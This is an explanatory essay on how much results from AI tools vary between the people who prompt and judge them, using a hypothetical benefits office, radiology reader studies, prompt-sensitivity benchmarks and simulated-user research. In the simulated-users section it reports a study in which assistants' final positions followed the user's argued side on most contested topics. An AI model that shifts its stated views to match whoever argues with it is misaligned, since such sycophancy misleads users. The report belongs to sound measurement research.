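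One rerun of each of the 240 saved prompts is enough to estimate the office's average sampling variance. More reruns are useful for studying individual prompts. With a sampling variance of 8, the average of 20 reruns has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so chance has little effect when the manager compares Ames's prompt with Eklund's. The reruns would also show whether a four-line summary like Farah's produces more variable answers than the full file.

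### Swapping outputs

To separate the effect of prompting from the effect of judging, the manager can show one caseworker's output to another. Suppose Brandt, Castillo and Farah each judge all three of the outputs they got on the cleaner's claim:

| Output obtained by | Brandt's final score | Castillo's final score | Farah's final score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt (58) | 58 | 60 | 51 | 56.3 |
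| Castillo (47) | 47 | 55 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Farah (53) | 53 | 58 | 46 | 52.3 |
| Average | 52.7 | 57.7 | 45.7 | |

Differences between the rows come from prompting and settings (plus sampling, unless the manager averages reruns), and differences between the columns come from judging. On this claim, judging matters slightly more, with a range of 12 points compared with 9 for the row differences. Farah refused the cleaner's claim based on his own output but would have paid it based on Brandt's, while Castillo would have paid it based on any of the three outputs.

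The table also shows how much a change in the output changes the decision. The outputs differ by up to 11 points. Brandt's final scores differ by the same amount, but Castillo's differ by only 5. The manager needed this information earlier, when subtracting sampling variation from the remainder.

With all six caseworkers and 20 claims, a full swap takes 720 judgments, and by the third version of a claim most people would repeat their previous answer. Instead, each caseworker could judge their own output and one colleague's on every claim, with a different colleague each time and a few weeks between the two judgments. That takes 240 judgments.

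The prompting and judging components needn't add up to the operator variance in normal work. Someone who knows they write harsh prompts may raise the scores afterwards, so the two habits cancel out. A swap would reveal both habits. Judges may also treat an output differently if they haven't seen the prompt. Eklund's 61 depended on a remark about late payslips, and a colleague who sees only the number can't question that remark. The manager could show the whole conversation instead, but caseworkers may then recognise their own. A swap also ends the conversation at the last answer, when a colleague who disliked that answer might have asked another question.

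No published study appears to have done a full swap, though one may exist under another name. Two studies did part of one. The ultrasound tool in Barinov and colleagues' study needs somebody to mark the region around the tumour. The researchers used the regions that each patient's original radiologist had marked, so the three study radiologists all judged output that somebody else had set up. But each case had only one such output, so the study can't show how much a different radiologist's marking would have changed the decisions. The researchers also shifted the corners of each region at random by up to 20%, which moved the tool's output across the boundary between "probably benign" and "suspicious" in about 3% of cases. Random shifts may not resemble the differences between real radiologists, however.

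Bean and colleagues used transcripts to find where things went wrong. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time. When participants did the prompting, the models named one in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. So information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the models and when they used the models' replies. These figures are averages, and because no second participant judged the same conversation, the study can't show how much people differed at either stage.

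### More operators or more cases

The level component of 16 is estimated from six caseworkers. If caseworkers' levels follow a bell curve, the chi-square distribution gives a rough margin of error. With k operators, the 95% interval runs from (k − 1)/b to (k − 1)/a times the estimated variance, where a and b cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For six operators, a is 0.83 and b is 12.83, so the interval runs from about 0.4 (5/12.83) to 6 (5/0.83) times the estimate.

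| Operators | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 to 39 |
| 6 | 0.4 to 6 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.7 to 1.6 |

For the office, the interval for the variance runs from about 6 to 96, so the standard deviation between caseworkers could be anywhere from 2.5 points, a minor nuisance, to 10 points, a scandal. One unusual person like Ames makes the estimate even less certain than the table suggests, because the formula relies on a normal distribution.

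More claims hardly help. They show more precisely how harsh Ames is, but not how common people like Ames are. The variance components from the office give the following standard errors for the level component, assuming two rounds of scoring:

| Caseworkers | Claims | Total scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 240 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 24,000 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 240 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 800 | 5.7 |

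Spreading the same 240 scores across 20 caseworkers would achieve more than using a hundred times as many claims. Radiologists design their studies on the same principle. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of such studies, reports that once a radiologist has read 20 cases, researchers learn more by giving those cases to a second radiologist than by giving the first one another 20.

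Six claims would still be too few to represent the office's caseload, and the intraclass correlation depends on the mix of claims. The precision of the pattern component also depends on how many people take part, because a single habit, Farah's distrust of irregular income, affects his reactions to many claims at once. The calculation that makes this component equally precise in both of the 240-score designs misses this, because it treats his reaction to each claim as a separate draw.

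### Reader studies in radiology

Radiologists call their crossed design a multi-reader multi-case study. Typically, several radiologists read the same scans with and without AI to find out whether AI improves accuracy for radiologists and patients beyond those in the study. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

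Obuchowski and Rockette's method starts by calculating one AUC for each reader under each condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the model as

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where i is the condition (with or without AI) and j is the reader. The term τ is the average effect of the condition, R is how much better or worse than average a reader is, and τR is how much more or less than average that reader gains from AI. The last term, ε, is the error from having a limited set of cases.

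These errors are correlated because everybody reads the same scans, so an unusually easy set raises all the AUCs together. An ordinary analysis of variance would treat the errors as independent. The method instead allows for three covariances between errors: those of the same reader under different conditions, of different readers under the same condition, and of different readers under different conditions. Researchers estimate these covariances from the data, for example by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every AUC. If different readers' errors are more alike under the same condition than under different ones, part of AI's apparent benefit may come from the choice of scans. Adding readers doesn't average that part out, so the method widens the margin of error.

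Someone studying operators is interested in the variances of R and τR, which are mostly a nuisance for the original question. But an AUC depends only on the order of a reader's scores, so Ames could subtract eight points from every claim and keep the same AUC. Two readers can also have equal AUCs while disagreeing about which patients have cancer, because the method doesn't separate out case-by-case disagreements. And in a typical reader study everyone sees the same AI output, so the design covers only how they judge it.

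Collecting decisions as well as scores solves the problem with levels. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study that uses Obuchowski and Rockette's method, also recorded whether each reader would recall each patient. AI improved the AUC modestly but did not significantly change the accuracy of recall decisions.

Many reader studies are also too small to measure differences between readers. Without AI, the three radiologists in Barinov and colleagues' study had AUCs of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.73. With only three readers, the upper confidence limit on the variance between them is 39 times the estimate, so these similar AUCs are weak evidence that radiologists differ little.

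### Random assignment and usage logs

A crossed study takes people away from their work, and they may be more careful when they know that no claimant is waiting. A study can instead assign real claims to caseworkers at random, as some courts do with bail cases, and compare the results. Given the office's variance components, Ames would pay about 50% of her claims and Dube about 75%. With 200 claims each, that gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

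But Farah would also pay about 75%, and nothing would look wrong. A pattern difference shows up only if somebody thinks to compare payment rates for particular groups, such as people with irregular incomes. Random assignment therefore measures level differences well but can miss pattern differences, which are the larger component in this office.

Ordinary usage logs take even less effort to collect, but they record people working on tasks they chose themselves. O'Brien distinguishes controlled experiments from "free play", in which testers watch natural use and label what happened. If Castillo takes most of the claims from the cleaner's employer, the results will reflect those claims as well as Castillo's judgment. Similarly, people may write longer prompts for harder claims, so long prompts could appear to cause errors. Adjusting for the type of claim helps only to the extent that the log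 records what made a claim hard. Logs are more useful for finding out which prompting habits exist, and the manager can then take claims from the logs for a crossed study.

### Learning during the study

Caseworkers change as they use the assistant. They may come to trust it too much, start ignoring it or learn when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which for a caseworker's 50th claim would be:

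| Effect | Caseworker who had | Compared with one who had |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Help on all 50 claims | No help |
| Immediate | Help on the 50th claim only | No help |
| Habituation | Help on all 50 claims | Help on the 50th claim only |
| Skilling | Help on the first 49 claims only | No help |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. It can therefore be close to zero when an assistant helps people at first and harms them later. A negative skilling effect means people have become worse at working alone.

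Many trials decide at random, claim by claim, whether the caseworker gets the AI assistant's help. If earlier help influences later decisions, this gives a biased estimate of the global effect, which is the effect of always having help rather than never having it. Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions. Having it makes a caseworker 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it at first, and constant use eventually adds another 20. Each additional point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.6 points (0.8 − 0.2), so constant use raises accuracy by 18 points. But if a coin toss decides whether the caseworker gets help on each claim, the habit builds up only half as far. The estimated benefit is then 12 points, a third less than the benefit of constant use. This follows from Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model of growing reliance.

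They propose a "stepped double wedge" instead. Some people always have help, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. The design needs at least 2T people for T time periods. Six caseworkers could cover three periods, but with only one person on each schedule, Ames's harshness would look like an effect of her schedule. Precision also requires more people. In simulations of growing reliance, the new design estimated the global effect more accurately than claim-by-claim randomisation only with more than about 175 people when earlier exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when it had a weak one.

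The framework assumes a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi note that it doesn't cover language models, because their output depends on the user's prompts and they can adapt to the user. The four effects are also averages across people, whereas operator variance depends on whether people change at different speeds. If Brandt comes to accept everything while Castillo grows sceptical, the average may stay the same while the gap between them widens.

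Simpler precautions would help the benefits office considerably. Caseworkers can practise on claims that are left out of the analysis. Giving each person the claims in a different random order prevents learning from being mistaken for a difference between claims. If the average score rises between the first round and the second, the manager can add a term for the round to the variance model, so that this shift doesn't inflate the remainder. Where a study compares two ways of working, half the participants should start with each. Barinov and colleagues didn't do this. Their radiologists achieved AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 when they saw the AI's output after making their own judgment, and 0.80 to 0.83 when they saw it at the start. Everyone worked the second way last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

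### Simulated users

Recruiting 20 caseworkers is expensive, so researchers may be tempted to use language models as the users instead. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* comes closest to an operator study with simulated people. It reran 300 conversations about contested topics with each of eight models in the user's role, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge model then classified the assistant's final position. Agreement between pairs of user models averaged about 73% and ranged from roughly 68% to 81%. Among the conversations with verdicts for all eight user models, all eight verdicts matched in only 45%.

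Verdicts matched only 79% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user twice, so replacing the user seems to add only about six percentage points of disagreement. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the 79% comes from 148 conversations and has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The eight models also had the same instructions, including which side to argue, and the side mattered far more than which model argued it. When the user argued a case without asking for an opinion, the median assistant's final position followed the user's side on 79% of topics. Real caseworkers bring their own views, so a simulation that assigns those views leaves out much of what makes operators differ.

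The study included no human users. Where researchers have compared simulated users with real ones, the simulated users have been too much alike. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a Chinese video platform, using actions such as liking, sharing and buying. For real users, the typical distance within one person's behaviour was 0.29 times the distance between different people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so individuals were much harder to tell apart. These users were watching videos rather than operating an AI tool, but an operator study needs to reproduce a similar balance between how much each person varies and how much people differ from one another.

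In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, simulated patients did the same task as the human participants. Ten simulated patients tried each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of these combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients' success at naming relevant conditions was unrelated to how well people did on the same scenarios.

Simulated users are also easier to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated the customer, and people were polite about a third as often. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating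 the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators in coding and writing and found a large gap between their behaviour and the range of real users' behaviour. Combining complementary simulators partly closed that gap.

The choice of simulator can change a study's results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate rose from 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer to 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. On a smaller set of tasks with real American customers, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A study with only simulated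 customers could have missed this difference between operators.

It is also hard to simulate how people judge an AI's answers. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models whether they would rely on a partly visible AI answer or look the answer up, and compared their choices with published results from people. The closest model, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. One very small model always looked the answer up, while another relied on nearly every confident answer. All the models were small or old, so current ones may do better.

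Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. A study of operator variance should cut costs by using fewer tasks, and include as many people as the budget allows.

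## How prompts and settings change the output

Most research on configuring and prompting involves no caseworkers. Researchers send a model many versions of the same case, varying the wording or format of the request, and check how often the answer changes. This measures the model's prompt sensitivity. Nobody accepts, edits or overrides the answers, so these studies cover only the stages before a person judges the output. The researchers also write the prompts or have another model write them.

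### What the tests vary

For the cleaner's claim, a thorough test would change these things, separately or in combination:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Rate the evidence for this claim" or "How strong is the evidence here?" |
| Format | The file as plain text or as a table, with or without typing errors |
| Label order | "Pay or refuse" or "refuse or pay" |
| Persona | "You are a strict auditor" or no role at all |
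| Context | With or without the office's rules and a sample claim |
| Model | One company's chatbot or another's, an old version or a new one |
| Temperature | 0 or 1 |

Changes that look minor can have large effects. Messing cites one experiment in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 percentage points, and another in which reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places in the ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

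Researchers compare the sources using the same kind of variance model as the benefits office, with prompts in place of caseworkers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* gave ten prompts to each of 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran every combination 100 times. Each prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. The researchers counted the ideas, and an automated scorer rated their originality from 1 to 5.

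| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt-by-model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Reruns of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The gap between 36% and 4% comes largely from the choice of prompts. One prompt was a plain request, and four others made minor changes to it, such as reordering words or adding spelling mistakes. The remaining five used deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona or warning it against generic ideas. None of these strategies concerned the number of ideas, and a prompt that demanded exactly 50 would probably have made the 4% much larger.

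The shares also change for an office that has only one chatbot, because differences between models no longer count. The prompt-by-model row is then part of the prompt's effect, since it describes how a prompt works on that particular model. Averaged over the 12 models, prompts would account for 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% of that in the number of ideas.

### Questions with right answers

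*Brittlebench* applies the idea to tests in which each answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0). Its full formula has three parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

Here D is the question, P the version of the prompt and R the run. The first part is large when a model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when the answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the prompt changes, and the third when the answer changes between identical runs. Brittlebench has no reruns, so the shares it reports for prompts also include the third part.

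Suppose a model answers ten questions under several versions of a prompt. It gets six right in every version, two wrong in every version, and two right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of the last two questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across versions and the other eight have none, so the average over the ten questions is 0.05. Prompts therefore account for 0.05/0.21, or 24%, of the total variance.

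Now suppose a better model also gets the two hard questions right every time. The two unstable questions are still unstable, but the total variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the prompts' share rises to 56%. A high share can therefore reflect an easy test rather than a model that has become more sensitive to prompts.

Brittlebench reports shares of roughly half for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) it tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper suggests that this kind of saturation explains why prompts dominate on some tests, including MMLU.

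The effect of rewording a prompt also depends on the kind of change. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, while the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered it by 6.5. For GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.7 and 9.3 points. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the language, making some questions easier to understand.

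### Sorting texts into categories

Social scientists increasingly have language models label texts, a task that resembles a caseworker's decision more closely than inventing uses for a bottle does.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* tested 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, at temperature 0. The model had to decide what type of answer a question called for, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was right 81% of the time when the prompt told it to examine the question's meaning, but only 55% of the time when the prompt asked what kind of answer the asker would expect. On average, two prompts gave a question the same label about 71% of the time.

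The paper reports much more stability on a second task, in which models rated the truthfulness of short texts on a six-step scale. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the correct rating ranged only from 0.755 to 0.770 across prompts. The paper attributes this stability to the model's knowledge of the facts. But closeness gives partial credit for near misses and is averaged over 1,200 texts, so it can stay the same while many individual ratings change. Two prompts produced exactly the same rating only 46% to 71% of the time, depending on the pair, which is no better than the average on the first task. A manager who checked only the office's average score could likewise miss large changes for individual claimants.

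In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) changed the content of the instructions as well as their wording. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and divided the instructions into six parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, label wording, background on the study and a cue to reason step by step. Including or omitting each part gave 2⁶ = 64 prompts, which they ran on seven open-weight models. Three human coders labelled the same texts using the complete instructions.

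Disagreement here is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different labels, calculated in the same way as the chance that two caseworkers disagree about a payment. In the studies where human coders agreed relatively well, this chance for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was 4.1% on texts that all three coders labelled the same way and 16.5% on texts that divided them. Five other models also disagreed more on the texts that divided the coders, and only the oldest model, Mistral 7B, did not.

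So prompts matter most for cases close to a boundary, just as caseworkers' differences matter most for claims that score near 50. The labels for these borderline texts also tend to change when the prompt stays the same. Nakamura and colleagues reran the labelling ten times at temperature 1, and GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the coders, compared with 11% of the others.

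### Wrong conclusions from reasonable settings

A few changed labels can alter a study's conclusion. For example, a researcher might have a model label every sentence in British Conservative and Labour manifestos, then use a regression to test whether the Conservative ones contain more right-wing economic positions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published research. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

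"LLM hacking" is when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anybody intended it. The study counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. With GPT-4o, 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference produced a false positive. When there was a real difference, the model's labels hid it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%, for a combined error rate of 36%. The overall risk, which is the average of the 26% and 36% rates, was 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. All the models tested are now old, and the larger ones did better, so current models may do better still.

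These percentages measure how often researchers would be wrong, not how often they would disagree. If every configuration gave the wrong answer on the same 31% of hypotheses, any two researchers would always agree. If instead 31% of configurations gave the wrong answer on each hypothesis, two researchers would disagree 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 43% of the time. The actual rate of disagreement is between zero and 43%.

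For nearly every hypothesis without a real difference, the choice of model and prompt could change the conclusion. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94% of these hypotheses, and at least one gave the correct result for 99%. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 70%. These figures show how often a dishonest researcher could find a false positive by searching through dozens of combinations. Two honest researchers who each tried one combination would disagree less often.

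Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variance that their statistical model could explain. This does not necessarily contradict the large effects of wording found elsewhere, because they compared only broad styles, such as brief and detailed prompts or prompts with and without examples. Their model also controlled for labelling accuracy, so if a better prompt reduced errors by making the labels more accurate, the model counted that reduction as an effect of accuracy rather than prompt style.

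Settings can have similarly large effects when models stand in for survey respondents. Researchers generate these "silicon samples" by asking a model to answer as particular people would. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) reanalysed a published example with 66 defensible alternative configurations. The correlation between the patterns in the simulated answers and those in real people's answers ranged from .23 to .84. In a separate test of 252 configurations, those that did well by one criterion often did badly by another, so it would be hard to name one best configuration for everybody.

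No single factor is always the most important. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, varied the model, persona, question framing, temperature and other choices for three questions from an American election survey. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variance and the model for 6.5%, but on the other two questions the model mattered most. The difference between Republican and Democratic answers persisted on all three questions, though settings changed its size and occasionally its direction.

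### Why more data can make an interval worse

Suppose the benefits office has the chatbot score a large sample of old claims, all with the same prompt, to forecast next year's budget. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average score is the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of claims. This interval accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for how much the average might have changed if the manager had written a different prompt.

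Let s be 10 points, and suppose that different reasonable prompts would give office averages with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average then has a variance of 100/n + 1. Adding claims reduces the first term but not the second. The interval keeps getting narrower around the average for this one prompt, which is probably not the average over all reasonable prompts:

| Claims scored | Usual interval | How often it contains the average over all reasonable prompts |
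|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±3.9 | 92% |
| 100 | ±2.0 | 83% |
| 400 | ±1.0 | 62% |
| 2,500 | ±0.4 | 30% |
| 10,000 | ±0.2 | 15% |

Messing calls the full uncertainty "total evaluation error". Its sources include the choice of prompt, the choice of AI judge when a model does the scoring, and the interactions of these choices with each other and with the items. Messing showed the effect of leaving these sources out with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. AI judges scored the same pairs of answers. With 100 pairs, the usual interval for one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 pairs it contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. An interval that included the missing sources had at least 95% coverage throughout.

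If the office uses only one prompt, it can't learn how much other prompts would change the average, no matter how many claims it scores. It needs a small pilot, in which the manager could write five versions of the prompt, have the chatbot score the same 40 claims with each, and estimate the variance components from the mean squares, as in the study of caseworkers. If the estimated variance component for prompts is 1, the correct interval for 10,000 claims and one prompt is about ±2.0, ten times as wide as the usual one.

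The pilot can be small because it needs to cover several prompts rather than many claims. In one of Messing's tests, a pilot led to broadly the same recommendations for improving the design as a full run eight times its size. But the 95% interval for a variance estimated from five prompts, calculated with the formula used for six caseworkers, runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. The corrected interval is therefore only approximate, though much better than one that sets the prompt component to zero.

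### One model with two scores

The software around a model, which developers call a harness, can matter as much as the prompt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the harness sets which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between requests and how the system manages long conversations.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments without being told the rules or the goal. *Results*, a table from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, dated 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this score on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

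ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups for the model's predecessor. The standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, at $19,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on an official set-up that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the set-up as well as the model, while ARC Prize defended a common set-up as the fair way to compare models.

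The choice of set-up can also decide which model ranks higher. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has 97.7%. But on the standard set-up, Fable is ahead with 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

Smaller differences between models are even less certain. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, four have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing also included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

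Astra's gap of 29.7 points is the effect of one configuration choice. Operator variance also depends on how many people choose each set-up. If a share p of operators uses one set-up and the rest use the other, the resulting variance is p(1 − p) × 29.7². With an even split, the standard deviation is about 15 points. If only one operator in 20 uses the standard set-up, it is 6.5 points. If an IT department chooses for everyone, it is zero, but the department's choice could still raise or lower everybody's results by about 30 points.

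### When paraphrase tests understate operator variance

A prompt sensitivity test measures how much a set of prompts can change the output, but operator variance depends on which prompts people actually write and how often they write each one.

Paraphrase tests deliberately keep the content fixed. Brittlebench used an AI judge to check the kinds of changes most likely to alter a question's meaning, and 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed for the answer. Nobody checks caseworkers' prompts this way. Farah, whose four-line summary omits most of the cleaner's file, got a score of 53. Eklund, who added a remark about late payslips that isn't in the file, got 61. Twenty paraphrases of Brandt's request, all with the full file attached, might return scores within a point or two of 58, which would wrongly suggest that prompting hardly matters.

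People also have different goals. One caseworker may ask whether the evidence justifies a payment, while another asks what is missing from the file. A paraphrase test would exclude the second request because it doesn't mean the same as the first. Caseworkers can also reply to an answer they find odd, so two conversations that start with a small difference may diverge, which the text-labelling tests don't measure because they end after one reply.

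Nakamura and colleagues come closer to testing real omissions, because half of their prompts lack the classification rules and half lack the definition. But every prompt included the complete text. In the benefits office, this would be like caseworkers sometimes leaving out the rules while always including every payslip.

Even the wording in these tests may be too uniform. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* used 20 prompts written by a single researcher, and it acknowledges that a group would probably produce more variation. The choice of cases can also reduce variation. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues found that labels vary most between prompts on such texts.

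### When they overstate it

Other features of these tests make the spread too large. Brittlebench's typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, and another setting puts five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. Few caseworkers write prompts like these. Baumann and colleagues included only configurations they considered plausible, but gave equal weight to all of them, from GPT-4o to models with a billion parameters. They acknowledge that researchers are more likely to choose some configurations than others. If nearly everyone picks one of the best models, the weak ones contribute little to the differences between researchers.

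Many operators can't choose their settings. If the employer fixes the model and the temperature, neither adds variance between colleagues. A shared prompt template also removes some of the variance from wording.

Tests that don't rerun the same prompt, such as Brittlebench, also count sampling variation as an effect of the prompt. People sometimes correct the output they receive, as Castillo did in the swap, so different outputs can lead to the same decision.

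A single test can overstate the operator's effect in some ways and understate it in others. Brittlebench has too many typos and no missing payslips, and nobody can tell from its results alone which matters more. The answer may depend on how often people make one particular mistake. On multiple-choice questions, Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance to prompt wording, based on four prompts whose accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because it broke the rule that all versions must ask for the same answer format. Had it been included, with the incomplete responses marked wrong, prompt wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance. The 2.7% figure is the better guide for operators who always remember the instruction, and the 70% figure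 is better for a group in which one in five forgets it.

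## What happens when different people prompt the same tool

Researchers have to let people do the prompting to find out how often they forget such an instruction or leave out half the file. The few experiments that do this differ in how much of the process from prompt to decision they cover. In the one that best isolates prompting, participants prompted the tool by clicking and drawing on images instead of writing.

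### Points and boxes on CT scans

A promptable segmentation model outlines an object that a user points to in an image, for example by clicking on the middle of a bone or drawing a box around it. The same prompt on the same image always gives the same outline, so any difference between two users' outlines of that image comes from their prompts rather than from sampling variation.

In *Prompting with the human-touch*, Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 medical students to mark bones and metal implants on CT slices of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip. Each student went through 600 slices, once to place points and once to draw boxes. The students didn't know that 230 of these slices were repeats. The instructions defined a correct point as the spot furthest from the bone's edge and a correct box as the tightest one around the bone. Students practised first, received written feedback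 and corrected their work until they understood the definitions.

| Median | Same student, repeated slice | Two different students | Student and ideal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between points | 0.98 mm | 1.37 mm | 1.50 mm |
| Overlap of boxes | 93.0% | 90.1% | 90.6% |

Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The ideal prompts are calculated from hand-drawn outlines. The first column of figures shows what gauge studies call repeatability, and the second shows reproducibility.

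Magg and colleagues don't report the student's share of the variance, but their medians give a rough estimate. The squared distance between two clicks is proportional to the variance behind them, and 0.98² is about half of 1.37². So about half of the variance in where students click on a given bone comes from each student's own inconsistency, and the rest comes from level and pattern differences between students. This estimate assumes that both sets of distances have similar distributions, and it largely ignores the occasional click that lands far away.

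The last column suggests that the students also shared some errors. If they had scattered evenly around the ideal point, a typical student would have been about 0.97 mm from it (the typical distance between two students, 1.37 mm, divided by √2), but the actual distance was 1.50 mm. Most students probably missed in the same direction on some bones, and averaging the clicks of all 20 would not correct that.

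Agreement was best on round shapes, such as the small bones of the wrist, and worse on long, thin or ring-shaped ones. The hip looks like an hourglass on a slice, and people can reasonably disagree about where its middle is.

### From the click to the outline

The researchers compared 11 models available by July 2025 and gave the students' prompts to the best of them. They scored accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's outline matched the hand-drawn one. With the students' prompts instead of ideal ones, accuracy fell by 2.07 points for models that work on one slice at a time and by 1.06 points for models that extend the outline through the whole scan. Most published tests of these models use ideal prompts, so their reported accuracy is probably a little too high. But this loss is a difference in average accuracy and doesn't measure how much results varied between students, since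 it could have been just as large if all 20 had placed identical prompts.

Operator variance depends on how much the outline changes from one person's prompt to another's. Magg and colleagues tested whether outlines became less similar as prompts moved further apart. Nearly all the models showed this relationship when the same student marked a slice twice. The two exceptions among the whole-scan models were nnInteractive, when given both a point and a box, and SAM2.1 T, when given only a point.

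The researchers then repeated the test for these two models with prompts from different people, starting with the student whose prompts were closest to everyone else's. SAM2.1 T failed immediately. nnInteractive passed for the most typical students but failed at about the sixth of the 20. A hospital that tested the tool with one careful radiologist could therefore conclude that exact prompt placement doesn't matter, then find that it does once the whole department uses the tool.

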